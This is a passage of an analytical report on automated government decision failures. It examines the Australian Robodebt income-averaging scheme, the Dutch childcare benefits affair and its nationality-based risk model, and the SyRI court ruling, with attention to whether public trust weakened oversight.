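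Other people's complacency could still hurt these groups. If the comfortable majority trusts the government, fewer people may read a newspaper story about wronged claimants or write to their members of parliament about it. None of these surveys measured how people respond to errors that affect somebody else.

### Optimism and checking

It is tempting to read optimism about government AI as a sign that people will check it less. There are several problems with this.

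The OECD asked about what agencies could do with AI in the future, not about a current decision such as a letter on this month's housing benefit. It advises against treating the answers as fully informed, stable attitudes. It suggests that, for many people, "AI" may be a broad shorthand that reflects media stories or their general trust in government and technology.

People can also be optimistic about AI for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Someone who expects AI to save money but not to be fair counts as partly optimistic, yet she may be the first to check that her payment is correct. Someone who is confident that humans will keep the final say is trusting a safeguard, and she may ask for a human review sooner than a pessimist who thinks nobody will read the request.

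Even if optimists check less, the effect on a whole country could be small. Suppose 20% of optimists check a given decision, compared with 25% of everyone else. In country A from the invented example, where 22% of people are optimists, 23.9% of people would check. In country B, where 42% are optimists, 22.9% would. A 20-point difference in the share of optimists therefore changes the share of people who check by one point.

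Questions about what people have done would be more useful, and the OECD asked at least one. On average, 11% of people had contacted a politician or government official in the past year. In Switzerland only 8% had contacted a politician, although 54% thought that a member of parliament would give them a meaningful reply, the highest share of any OECD country surveyed. In Ireland 49% had contacted one, although only 30% expected a meaningful reply from a member of parliament. The low Swiss figure might reflect complacency, but the Swiss may have less to complain about, and Irish politicians traditionally help voters with their problems at public offices. The OECD also picked out these two countries because they were unusual.

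A better survey would ask people whether they checked the last decision they received from a public body, whether they found a mistake and what they did about it. Nordic statistical offices can also link survey answers to administrative records. With enough respondents, Statistics Denmark could compare how often people with high and low trust appealed after similar decisions, and what share of their appeals they won. If trusting people appealed less but won a larger share, they would probably be leaving out mainly the weak cases, but if their share was no larger, they would probably be leaving real mistakes unchallenged.

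## Robodebt in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen after people object to a decision, which surveys reveal little about. The federal government used the scheme from 2015 to 2019 to recover benefits that it believed it had overpaid. People objected loudly, but the scheme continued for almost three more years. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, later called it "neither fair nor legal". Its *Report* (2023) contains its findings and 57 recommendations. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023), reproduces the report's overview of events.

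The scheme involved two government departments. Human Services ran the benefits offices, known as Centrelink, and designed the scheme. Social Services was responsible for benefits policy and law.

### From a tax record to a debt

The scheme turned a tax record into a debt in six steps:

1. The tax office told Human Services how much each employer had paid a person in a given year.
2. Software compared this with the income that the person had declared to Centrelink.
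3. If the figures differed, Human Services wrote to the person and asked for an explanation online.
4. If the person didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or simply agreed with the employer's figure, the software spread the pay evenly over the fortnights of the period that the employer had given. This was often the whole financial year.
5. Wherever the averaged income was too high for the benefit paid in that fortnight, the software recorded an overpayment. It added these up and could put a 10% penalty on top.
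6. Human Services collected the debt by reducing the person's current benefit, arranging repayments, sending debt collectors or taking tax refunds.

Suppose a woman earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 on benefit with no income. She declares all her income correctly, so she owes nothing. Her employer reports 26,000 dollars for the year, which the software averages to 1,000 dollars a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above 100 dollars, the software calculates that each of her 13 payments was 450 dollars too high and that she owes 13 × 450, or 5,850 dollars. The 10 percent penalty brings the bill to 6,435 dollars.

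If her employer had reported the exact dates, the software would have averaged her pay over the 13 fortnights she worked and found no debt. But employers only had to name the financial year.

Averaging can also miss real debts. Suppose a man on benefit all year earns 200 dollars in every second fortnight and declares none of it. Centrelink overpays him by 50 dollars 13 times, for a total of 650 dollars. Averaging spreads his income to 100 dollars a fortnight, which is too little to reduce the benefit, so he appears to owe nothing. The formula was therefore a poor way to find overpayments, as well as being unfair.

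Human Services had evidence of this before it started. In 2014 it compared debts calculated by averaging with debts that staff had worked out by hand, and just over 95% were different, according to the Attorney-General’s Department's *Summary of the report*. (Some of the differences may have been small, so this is not the share of false debts.)

Before Robodebt, Human Services already matched tax data with benefit records and used mismatches to choose about 20,000 files a year for review. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, required the employer to give details. Officers seldom used averaging, and usually did so with the person's agreement. Under Robodebt, people had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months.

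By late 2016 Human Services was sending 20,000 letters a week, the same number of files it used to review in a year. It left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to use the website.

In the 2015 pilots, about 60% of people did not respond. Some had probably moved house or stopped reading messages from Centrelink. Other people went online and confirmed the annual figure, which was often correct, but nobody warned them that the software would then average it. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76% of those whose cases had gone through the online system.

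### Lessons from a simple formula

Robodebt's software used simple arithmetic, not machine learning. People with payslips could have found the mistake by hand if their debt notices had explained the calculation. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, described the problem in a letter to the minister in December 2016, three months after the full online launch. The fault was therefore easy to find compared with one in a machine-learning system.

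Parts of the design would have done harm with any technique. The system treated a missing reply as evidence of a debt, and officers no longer checked whether a figure made sense. Human Services also measured its errors leniently. It said that about 80% of the letters from the second half of 2016 had led to a debt, but that figure included false debts from averaging, so the error rate was higher than the 20% critics cited. If the department had trained a machine-learning system on those results, the system would probably have learned to pick out people with irregular work.

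In early 2017 the department added a manual step before each debt based on averaged income, but it continued to use averaging. Staff who approved these debts were following the department's policy, so their review couldn't correct it, and automation bias was hardly the problem.

### The 2014 advice and the Cabinet

In late 2014 Social Services sought advice from its own lawyers, who said that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with the law, which ties the benefit to the income of each fortnight. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, received a briefing that the plan would need a change in the law. He signed the briefing on 20 February, agreeing that the departments should develop the plan and work on the necessary legislation.

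Less than five weeks later, a Cabinet committee approved a version that did not mention averaging and said no legislation was necessary. It still projected 866,857 reviews and savings of about $1.1 billion.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), published in March, explains part of this change. On 27 February 2015 Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, told two officials at Social Services that the revised plan would not involve averaging, although he knew that it would. According to the technology magazine Information Age, he also knew that his department could carry out fewer than 30,000 manual reviews a year, about a tenth of what the plan required. The commission found that he had intentionally misled Social Services and that this was serious corrupt conduct.

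But Withnell's deception doesn't fully explain why the check failed. The Royal Commission concluded that by 25 March, the day of the Cabinet committee's decision, the two officials could not have doubted that the plan used averaging. They had come to accept Human Services' view that averaging "as a last resort" was an old practice and needed no new law. The finance department must also have understood that the savings depended on averaging, and saw no problem. The Royal Commission concluded that Withnell had meant to mislead the Cabinet committee itself, but the National Anti-Corruption Commission was not satisfied that he had.

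None of these people obtained independent legal advice. The anti-corruption commission thinks that if they had, the government would very likely have approved the scheme only with new legislation, if at all.

### The Ombudsman

In January 2017, after weeks of news stories about wrong debts, the Commonwealth Ombudsman began an investigation that included the scheme's legality. Officials from Social Services met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January and did not mention the 2014 advice. The department then asked one of the lawyers who had written that advice to advise again. This time she said averaging was permissible as a last resort, but she cited no legislation or case law. When the Ombudsman's office asked for legal advice on averaging in February, Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, left the 2014 advice out of the reply.

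However, Human Services had separately sent the Ombudsman the briefing Morrison had signed, which mentioned the need for legislation, so the Ombudsman's office asked again. On 1 March Social Services supplied both pieces of advice. It falsely claimed that Human Services had changed the plan after the 2014 advice and that legislation was therefore no longer necessary. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Wilson had intentionally misled or tried to mislead the Ombudsman, its second finding of serious corrupt conduct.

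Officials deceived the acting Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, but he also had two contradictory pieces of legal advice. Glenn later said he had doubted the department's account and should have referred the matter to a tribunal, according to InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023). A draft of his report included questions about legality, but the final version did not. InDaily's *Robodebt officials ‘co-wrote’ Ombudsman’s report* (2022) describes evidence that senior figures at Human Services had in effect helped to write the report.

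The published report concluded that the system's rules accurately reflected the legal requirements, and ministers used it to answer critics. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* quotes the Royal Commission's verdict that the investigation "did more harm than good". The next Ombudsman, Michael Manthorpe, also had doubts, but Human Services persuaded him to leave the question of legality out of a follow-up report in 2019.

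These assurances were circular. The head of Social Services declared the scheme lawful in a letter, relying on his staff without checking. The Ombudsman gave that letter substantial weight, and Michael Keenan, who became Minister for Human Services in December 2017, relied on the Ombudsman's report. Each trusted someone who seemed better placed to know, and none had an independent legal opinion.

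### Rulings, warnings and the courts

Some people challenged their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions, and won. On 8 March 2017, a month before the Ombudsman published his report, a tribunal member ruled that averaging did not provide enough evidence of a debt. Other members came to the same conclusion.

The law required the government to take account of such decisions, and Human Services should have referred them to Social Services, which could have appealed. Instead, Human Services corrected the individual files and kept averaging everyone else's income. In its own summary of cases, the department said there were no grounds for appealing the March ruling. An appeal would have taken the question to a higher level of the tribunal. First-level decisions were not published, so other claimants and their lawyers couldn't easily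 use them. In the earlier model's terms, the chance that a successful objection would expose the general fault was close to zero.

The table lists some other warnings, most of them from the Attorney-General's Department. The New Daily's *ATO passive in providing robodebt data* (2022) reports the one from the tax office.

| Date | Warning | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2017 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, emails the head of Human Services with her concerns | The head does not engage with them, the Royal Commission found |
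| By June 2017 | The consultancy PwC has almost finished a critical report for Human Services | Human Services pays for the report but never receives it |
| July 2017 | A tax official tells Human Services to agree to an urgent meeting or "cease and desist" | Averaging continues |
| July 2017 | The barrister Peter Hanks tells a legal conference that averaging is unlawful | The head of Human Services receives a summary that evening, but the department seeks no outside advice |
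| April 2018 | Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member, publishes a critical article | Social Services asks the law firm Clayton Utz for advice |
| August 2018 | Clayton Utz's draft advice says that averaging is not permissible | Social Services neither has the draft finalised nor acts on it |

When someone sued, Human Services could try to end the case by dropping the debt. In 2019 two people, Masterton and Amato, challenged their debts in the Federal Court. In March government lawyers advised that averaging could not establish Masterton's debt. Human Services recalculated the debt as zero in the hope of ending the case, but also began seeking advice from the Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer.

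That advice, given in September, was that averaged income could not by itself prove a debt. The government then settled Amato's case, and the court made a similar declaration. On 19 November 2019 the minister announced that the department would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income.

A manual version of the scheme began on 1 July 2015, so detection took about four years and five months, or three years and two months counted from the full online launch in September 2016. On either count, most of that time passed after the public criticism of December 2016. According to figures in the Australian Government's *Government Response*, Human Services started 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 afterwards. About four in five reviews therefore began after critics had explained the fault in public, though not all reviews led to false debts.

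Public complacency can't explain those last 35 months, whatever Australians' general level of trust at the time, because people made enough complaints to strain the department's system for handling them. If anything, the case shows how little objections achieve when the agency that receives them wants to continue the scheme.

### Complacent and deceived checkers

A checker is complacent if they could find a fault with ordinary effort but do not look, and deceived if they look but somebody hides the fault or lies about it. A case in which officials lied is therefore weaker evidence for the complacency hypothesis. But people who are inclined to believe a lie are easier to deceive, so a checker can be both deceived and complacent.

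The Ombudsman's staff noticed a discrepancy, asked a second question and received the 2014 advice. At that point an outside lawyer could have told them which advice was right. Withnell's lie was probably more effective at first, because the officials at Social Services had little other information about the revised plan. Four weeks later they knew about the averaging and accepted it anyway. The tribunal members who ruled against averaging were neither complacent nor deceived, but Human Services ignored them.

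It is harder to say which description fits the minister. The Royal Commission thought that Morrison should have asked why Social Services had reversed its view of the law without explanation, and that he had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he didn't. The National Anti-Corruption Commission disagreed. It cleared him and three officials of corrupt conduct, and gave several reasons for thinking that he could rely on the final proposal:

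- Departments often disagreed about a plan at first and settled their differences later.
- The heads of both departments had approved the proposal, and ministers treated such approval as a warranty.
- It was one of 51 proposals in the social services portfolio, and the committee met for four to six hours at a time over six to eight weeks.
- Morrison was not a lawyer.
- If he had asked, officials would probably have told him that Social Services now understood the plan better, and he could reasonably have accepted that.

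The last point is a good argument against blaming him, but it also shows how little a minister learns by asking his own department whether it is right. He would have done better to ask whether anyone outside the two departments had checked the law.

The commission was also deciding whether Morrison had been dishonest, and an honest minister can still be careless. Nobody can re-examine 51 proposals in a few weeks. But he had signed a briefing saying that this plan needed a new law, and the final version said that it didn't. Asking about that would have taken a few minutes, and the plan would affect hundreds of thousands of people. (Morrison swore that he had not seen the two documents as inconsistent, and the commission believed him.)

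AAP's *Grossly disappointing* reports that Morrison welcomed the report's conclusion that ministers must be able to rely on their departments' advice. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* objects that this gives ministers plausible deniability, since they can always say nobody advised them of a problem.

The commission wrote that members of the committee "trusted implicitly in the integrity of the Cabinet process". Such trust between people in government can weaken scrutiny even where the public does not trust the government. It may also be harder to avoid than public trust, because a committee with hundreds of pages to approve has to rely on others.

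The corruption findings came about partly because citizens objected. In 2024 the anti-corruption commission decided not to investigate the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it. After hundreds of complaints from the public, an inspector found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest, and a former High Court judge then reconsidered the decision. Unlike the people who complained about their debts, these complainants could turn to someone with the power to reopen the matter. Neither Withnell nor Wilson is likely to face prosecution, because courts cannot use the admissions they made to the commission against them.

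### Refunds and settlements

In 2020 the government agreed to refund $746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of almost $2,000 each. It also wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. The 470,000 incorrect notices mentioned earlier outnumber the people refunded because some people had more than one debt. The budget package that contained Robodebt was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years.

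Refunds did not compensate people for the distress or for what they had gone without. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) describes a Melbourne mother who lost $11,500 from her bank account overnight in 2017, despite agreeing to a repayment plan, and then could not afford medical care for her daughter. The Royal Commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after Human Services claimed they owed money.

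The government settled a class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to begin. The settlement was worth 112 million dollars, including legal costs, according to BTW Media. In his 2021 judgment on the case, Justice Murphy called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration". He thought ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but saw little evidence that they had known it was unlawful. He wrote that one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as the explanation. The Royal Commission later uncovered much more about what officials had known, and the claimants went back to court. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay them a further 475 million dollars.

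### What has changed in law

Responding to the corruption findings, Gallagher, Rowland and Plibersek said in *Statement on the NACC’s Operation Myrtleford report* that the government had accepted 56 of the Royal Commission's recommendations, in full or in principle. Officials told the anti-corruption commission that, by February 2026, the government had implemented those on legal advice to Cabinet and on the Ombudsman. Proposals to Cabinet must now state whether they need a change in the law and include any legal advice on that question. Departments have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman with investigations. If the Cabinet rule had applied in 2015 and officials had followed it, the Cabinet committee would have received the lawyers' warning.

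The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old tribunal in October 2024. By law it must publish decisions that involve a significant conclusion of law, so an agency would find it harder to ignore a series of rulings like those on averaging.

The Royal Commission was more cautious in its recommendations on automated decisions, recommending that the government "consider" a consistent legal framework and a body to monitor and audit the systems. It wanted agencies that automate decisions to offer a clear path to review, explain the process in plain language and make their rules available to independent experts.

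One change that is now law, an amendment to the Privacy Act, requires federal agencies and many companies to state in their privacy policies, from 10 December 2026, what kinds of significant decisions they make with computer programs and what kinds of personal information the programs use. This is a modest step, because an agency could have disclosed in its policy that software used tax data to calculate debts without mentioning averaging, and very few claimants would have read the policy.

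In 2025 the Ombudsman reported another fault in welfare software. From 2022 the law required officials to consider a job seeker's circumstances before cancelling payments for failure to meet certain obligations, but nobody updated the software to allow for this, and it cancelled the payments of 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024. That is about 36 people a month, so even if all of them had complained, their complaints would have been much easier to overlook than those about Robodebt.

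## The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority demanded that tens of thousands of parents repay childcare benefits, often in full and over small mistakes, and treated many of them as fraudsters. The highest court to hear the parents' appeals sided with the government for eight years, whereas in Australia, tribunals ruled against Robodebt's method and the government ignored them. Most of the harm in the Dutch case came from people applying harsh rules, but the affair has become a standard example of harm from government AI because the tax authority also used a machine-learning system to choose applications for checks.

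### How a small gap became a large debt

Childcare benefit pays part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study. A division of the tax authority, called the benefits office below, runs it. The benefit covers up to 96% of costs for parents on low incomes and a third for those on high incomes, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The office pays in advance and works out after the year ends how much each parent was due. Parents pay the rest themselves and must be able to prove they have done so.

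The law had no rule for parents who could prove only part of their payments. The benefits office decided that these parents were entitled to nothing and had to repay the whole year's benefit. The Council of State (Raad van State), whose judicial division is the highest court for these disputes, accepted this "all-or-nothing" reading in 2011 and abandoned it in October 2019.

The court later examined its own conduct in *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (Raad van State, 2021). In one case from the review, parents received 15,937 euros in 2014 and could not account for 2,174 euros. They owed the full amount under the all-or-nothing reading, but would owe roughly 2,174 euros under the proportional reading that the court adopted in 2019. For 2015 they could not account for about half of the money, so they would have owed a large sum under either reading.

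Parents with low incomes often owed the most, because they had received the most. The office had made few systematic checks before 2009 and then reviewed several years of past payments, so some families owed tens of thousands of euros. Parents could lose the entire benefit over a missing signature on a childcare contract.

Parents could normally repay in 24 monthly instalments, after which the office stopped collecting whatever was left. It refused this arrangement to anyone it considered guilty of "intent or gross negligence". According to Amnesty, it applied that label by default to parents it had already marked as fraudsters if they had received more than 10,000 euros in a year or owed more than 3,000 euros in total. The only purpose of the 3,000-euro threshold was to process thousands of requests for payment plans faster.

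Before the benefits law passed, the advisory division of the Council of State warned the government that a mass scheme needed a hardship clause, which lets officials depart from a rule when the result would be unfair. The government left the clause out, and parliament voted down amendments to add one.

### Investigations of whole groups

The best source on how the office chose people to investigate is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens). It describes how the office paid benefits first and checked claims later, so the system relied largely on trust and was open to abuse. In the "Bulgarian fraud", a criminal gang brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands, registered them at Dutch addresses and claimed benefits in their names. The office had already begun to focus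 on fraud in 2011, partly because politicians wanted it to, and this case strengthened that focus.

In 2013 the tax authority set up a team, known as CAF, to find people who organised fraud, such as the owners of childminding agencies. An investigation began with a tip from the police, a municipal health service or another part of the tax authority, for example about timesheets that did not add up or many logins from one internet address. Staff then retrieved data on the parents involved, including their nationalities, and summarised it in a "quick scan". Colleagues discussed the scan at a fortnightly meeting and chose the next step mainly from experience, because they had no fixed policy. Parents could come under suspicion because of the agency they had chosen.

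In the team's eleventh case, the office abruptly stopped the benefits of 232 families who used a childminding agency in Eindhoven. Another case, from 2014, involved a tip about 120 to 150 people whose tax returns came from a single internet address, linked to a Ghanaian organisation in Amsterdam. Nearly all of the returns contained false deductions for gifts. In response, the office retrieved data on every Ghanaian national who had applied for a benefit since the start of 2013, including 6,047 who had applied for childcare benefit. Even if all the original suspects were among those 6,047, more than 97% of the group had no known connection with the false returns.

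The tax authority also had to show that its new anti-fraud methods recovered enough money to cover their costs. Amnesty calls this a perverse incentive, because money recovered from innocent families counted as much as money recovered from gangs.

### What the scoring system did

From 2013 the office also used a "risk classification model" to pick out individual applications that were likely to contain errors. The machine-learning model was trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications. It compared each new application or change with those examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the home and the childcare. It assigned points for each indicator and converted the total into a risk score between 0 and 1. Every month, officials manually checked the 100 applications with the highest scores.

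One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Not having it raised the score, although the office's director said this could not produce a high score by itself. A foreign applicant's right to the benefit depends on lawful residence, but the model had no indicator for that. The data protection authority concluded that using nationality was discriminatory, because the office could have used less intrusive information and had no objective justification for treating foreigners differently. The office dropped the indicator in October 2018, after retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors.

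The model counted anyone with Dutch nationality as Dutch, including people with a second nationality. Press accounts often get this wrong. An article reproduced in the AI Incident Database, for example, says that the system treated dual nationality as a big risk indicator. Dual nationality did appear in the data that staff retrieved for group investigations, which were a separate process.

The officials who received a flagged application could not see which indicators had produced its score. They had less information than the civil servants in Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's experiment, who had a written evaluation next to each score. The Dutch officials checked the details themselves or asked the parent for documents, and the office could withhold the new payment in the meantime. They could then approve the application, correct it or, according to Amnesty, label the parent a fraudster.

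The director said the aim was to catch errors early, before a parent ran up a large debt. The aim was reasonable, and under milder rules an early check might have helped many parents.

### Did AI lead to 26,000 false accusations?

A common summary of the affair, repeated by the OECD, is that an AI system led to about 26,000 families being wrongly accused of fraud. Amnesty International's press release *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) similarly says that tens of thousands of parents were falsely accused "as a result" of the algorithm. Amnesty's full report, however, calls the model a "small but important" aspect of the affair and does not attribute all the harm to it.

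The dates and numbers don't fit the common summary. The office was already demanding repayments in 2009, four years before it had the model. According to the tax authority, CAF did not use the model to choose its cases, although staff sometimes looked up the scores of parents who were already under suspicion. And if the model picked 100 applications a month from January 2013 to December 2019, it picked 8,400 in all, less than a third of 26,000. Some of those were presumably correct, and others came from the same families. (The office also said that it checked in principle every application scoring above 0.8, which could have meant more than 100 in some months.)

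Another way to separate the two kinds of harm is to imagine the affair without one of its causes. In one widely cited case, a parent could not account for 190 euros and had to repay thousands. Under the same rules, an official who found her file without the model would have made the same demand. If the rule had been proportional, she would have had a late payment, some paperwork and a debt of about 190 euros, even with the model in use.

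The model would still have discriminated in that second case, which is wrong in itself. It made foreign parents more likely to face a check, and under the existing rules a check could ruin them. It would be more accurate to say that a discriminatory system helped decide whom the office checked, but the law and the way officials enforced it caused most of the harm afterwards.

### Two warnings in 2017

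On 8 March 2017 the Council of State ruled in favour of a parent from the Eindhoven case, because the office had stopped the payments carelessly and against the rules. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the benefits office, then wrote an internal memo. She advised that the office had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents. A reconstruction by the consultancy PwC, which the Council of State cites, found that the tax authority ultimately did nothing with the memo. As with the 2014 advice on Robodebt, an agency's own lawyer had seen the problem and her superiors carried on. (Palmen became the junior minister responsible for compensating the families in December 2024.)

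The National Ombudsman reported on the same 232 families in August 2017 and called their treatment disproportionately harsh. He did better than his Australian counterpart, who had cleared Robodebt four months earlier. But the tax authority did not have to follow his recommendations, and his report covered only a small fraction of the families in trouble. The Council of State probably did not think the criticism applied to its own rulings, since it had just decided in favour of parents from this group. Four advisory bodies had also warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could quickly put people in serious debt.

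### Why the highest court deferred

Many parents objected. The Council of State received 1,875 appeals about childcare benefit between 2008 and 2020 and ruled on 1,591 of them. About 1,000 concerned decisions that cut a parent's entitlement to zero. Parents won on some other points, but until October 2019 they lost on the all-or-nothing reading. In the earlier model's terms, an objection had a tiny chance of exposing the general fault, because the court best placed to expose it had approved the all-or-nothing reading.

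The court's review traces its strict reading of the law partly to the first cases. Many of the early appeals came from parents who could prove almost nothing, including some who could account for only 1,600 of 60,000 euros. A strict reading seemed right for them, and the judges applied it to everyone before they had seen many milder cases. From about 2015, the amounts parents could not account for were mostly much smaller, often only part of their own contribution, but by then the strict reading was established case law.

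The judges also thought families could manage the consequences of repayment, because they believed what the benefits office told them. When they asked about these consequences at hearings, the office's representatives always answered that parents could have a payment plan unless they had acted with intent or gross negligence. The plan would take account of what the parents could afford, and any debt remaining after two years would lapse.

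In reality, the office ignored some of the parents' other debts when it calculated what they could pay, so even parents with a plan could face forced collection. The label that ruled out a plan was often applied automatically. The judges saw little of this because other courts handled debt collection. They could have asked the office for evidence, and the review concludes that judges must question such information more critically.

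The Council of State knew about some of the problems it ignored. The district court in Rotterdam was already applying a proportional rule and wrote to the Council about it. Judges from both courts discussed the letter in February 2014, but the Council never answered it, and its rulings did not address Rotterdam's arguments. The Council debated the all-or-nothing reading internally in 2014 and 2016. Some of its judges and lawyers recalled that colleagues put great weight on consistency and that it was hard to voice unease about the results.

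From 2015 the court also steered about 100 cases towards a settlement. This helped those parents, but probably eased the pressure to change the rule. The lower courts did not know about the settlements, so they kept applying a rule that the highest court was quietly avoiding.

The court clearly trusted the administration too much on the payment plans, because it accepted the assurances of one party to the case. But trust does not explain why it left Rotterdam's letter unanswered, and the court was not deferential in general. From 2015 it examined government decisions more closely in disputes over gas extraction, nitrogen pollution and motorways. The judges seem to have formed their picture of childcare cases from the early appeals and from a political debate that was largely about fraud, and they believed the office partly because they doubted the parents.

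The court was reviewing its own conduct, so it had a reason to stress what others had failed to tell it. However, an outside committee supervised the review, and outside facilitators led the interviews with parents and their lawyers. The court also says that it could and should have changed course earlier, and it apologises.

In October 2019, the judges changed their reading of the existing law and found that it left room for proportionality after all, so no new law was needed. Their rulings put that principle back at the centre of Dutch debate about citizens and the state, according to Aarrass, Eleveld and colleagues in *De ontwikkeling van het evenredigheidsbeginsel in Nederland sinds de toeslagenaffaire*.

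### Parliament, journalists and the data protection authority

Parliament was slow to act as a check. Between 2013 and 2015, its members repeatedly criticised ministers for being too soft on benefit fraud. They also voted down a 2014 motion to investigate the harshness of the repayments.

This changed after the affair became public in 2018. Journalists at RTL Nieuws and the newspaper Trouw worked out what had happened to the families, and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept questioning ministers. In July 2020 parliament appointed a committee of inquiry. In its report that December, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), the committee blamed the courts as well as the government and parliament itself. The committee held that the highest administrative court should have set the law aside. Van Ettekoven (2021), the president of the court's judicial division,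 replied that it was very unusual for a parliamentary committee to judge a court on points of law.

The government resigned in January 2021. An election was due two months later anyway, and Mark Rutte won it and remained prime minister.

The data protection authority had been investigating since 2017. Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, reports that the complaints came from two childcare businesses, which could see a pattern across families that no single parent could. The childminding agency in Eindhoven had discovered in 2016 that the tax authority kept parents' second nationality in a spreadsheet. A nursery in Almere had complained after half of its parents, nearly all of them of foreign origin, lost their benefit.

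When the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, asked about this in July 2017, the tax authority replied that it had no data on the dual nationality of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for checks. In April 2019 the director of the benefits office admitted that this answer had been wrong or incomplete. According to a document of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the tax authority itself did not fully know during the investigation which of its other selection methods used nationality. The data protection authority published its report in July 2020, more than three years after the first complaint. Like the judges, a regulator that has to ask an agency how its software works depends on the agency's honesty.

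The junior finance minister accepted the report's conclusions at once, as she recalled in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021). The fault in the scoring system therefore took about seven years to detect.

In December 2021 the regulator fined the finance minister 2.75 million euros for the benefits office's handling of nationality data, as the technology magazine Computable reported. In 2022 it issued a second fine, of 3.7 million euros, for an illegal blacklist of suspected fraudsters at the tax authority. Because one part of the state was paying another, the publicity probably mattered more than the money.

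### Distrust of parents, trust in officials

Parents who asked the benefits office what was wrong with their application, or which document was missing, often got no answer. Officials referred to families with Caribbean roots as an "Antillean nest". Some parents lost their jobs or homes because of the debts, and some marriages broke up. Parents who went to court often had no lawyer, and judges had to reject many appeals unheard because the parent had missed a deadline or not paid the fee.

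Parents were at a disadvantage at both stages because officials distrusted their explanations, while the courts trusted the officials' account of what would happen to them. Parents also could not complain about a risk score they did not know existed, and the Council of State notes that none of them raised the risk profiles on appeal.

This is better evidence of complacency in an oversight body than anything in the Australian case, where the Ombudsman at least asked a second question. But the judges' trust in the benefits office is different from the public's trust in government, and the court's review does not connect the two. The public mood that influenced the judges was suspicion of benefit claimants, which could easily exist in a country with little trust in its government.

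### Compensation

In December 2020 the government promised at least 30,000 euros to every parent it had wrongly accused of fraud. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 had received the money, according to Amnesty International. By 2025 nearly 70,000 had applied, and the authorities had recognised roughly 40,000 of them as victims. The 40,000 include parents who suffered under the harsh rules but were never accused of fraud, so this figure, like the figure of 26,000, is not a reliable count of people harmed by AI.

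A flat sum is quick to pay but imprecise. A parent who lost 2,000 euros receives as much as one who lost 29,000. Those with larger losses have to show them in a procedure that can take years. The advisory division of the Raad van State, commenting on a bill to extend the scheme to more people, called its design generous and warned that the extension would create further imbalances and might cause more delays.

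### The ruling against SyRI

In a separate case, a Dutch court stopped a risk-scoring system that had not caused a scandal. SyRI, short for "system risk indication", combined data from several public bodies to identify people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. Civil rights groups, a trade union federation and two well-known writers sued the state. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The government did not appeal.

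Because the state had refused to disclose SyRI's risk model, neither the court nor the people affected could check how the system worked. The judges reasoned that this left the safeguards too weak to justify such an intrusion. The claimants did not have to prove that SyRI had wronged any specific person. In the childcare cases, by contrast, each parent had to contest their own repayment, usually against an office with professional representatives.

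The claimants in the SyRI case were organisations with lawyers, and they challenged the whole system. They did not need thousands of victims to complain first, so this kind of check can work even if the people affected by a system are trusting, frightened or unaware of it. The ruling still came more than five years after the law was introduced in 2014, and the challenge depended on somebody knowing that the system existed. SyRI had its own law, whereas the benefits office's model was largely unknown to the public.

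### Findings since 2024

A second parliamentary inquiry, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), reported in February 2024 on Dutch fraud policy since the 1990s. It concluded that parliament, the government and the courts had failed to protect people, and that a similar scandal could happen again.

Another case was already public by then. DUO, the agency that pays student grants, had used a discriminatory algorithm to decide which students to check for falsely claiming to live away from their parents. In *Profiled without protection* (2024), Amnesty International criticises the lack of proactive oversight and notes that no court had looked into the discrimination. In November 2024 the government set aside 61 million euros to repay about 10,000 students.

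The affair has not ended data-driven fraud profiling in the Netherlands. NL Times (2026) reported that a commission called for a halt to such profiling in May 2026, citing the risk of discrimination.

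## Cases from the Nordic countries

If high trust makes people careless about government software, the effect should be clearest in the Nordic countries, which are known for high trust in institutions and between strangers. Sweden, Denmark, Norway and Finland also digitalised their public services early, so they have had many opportunities to make mistakes. Not all of their failures involved AI, and one of the best documented came from a program that measured distances in straight lines.

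### School places in Gothenburg

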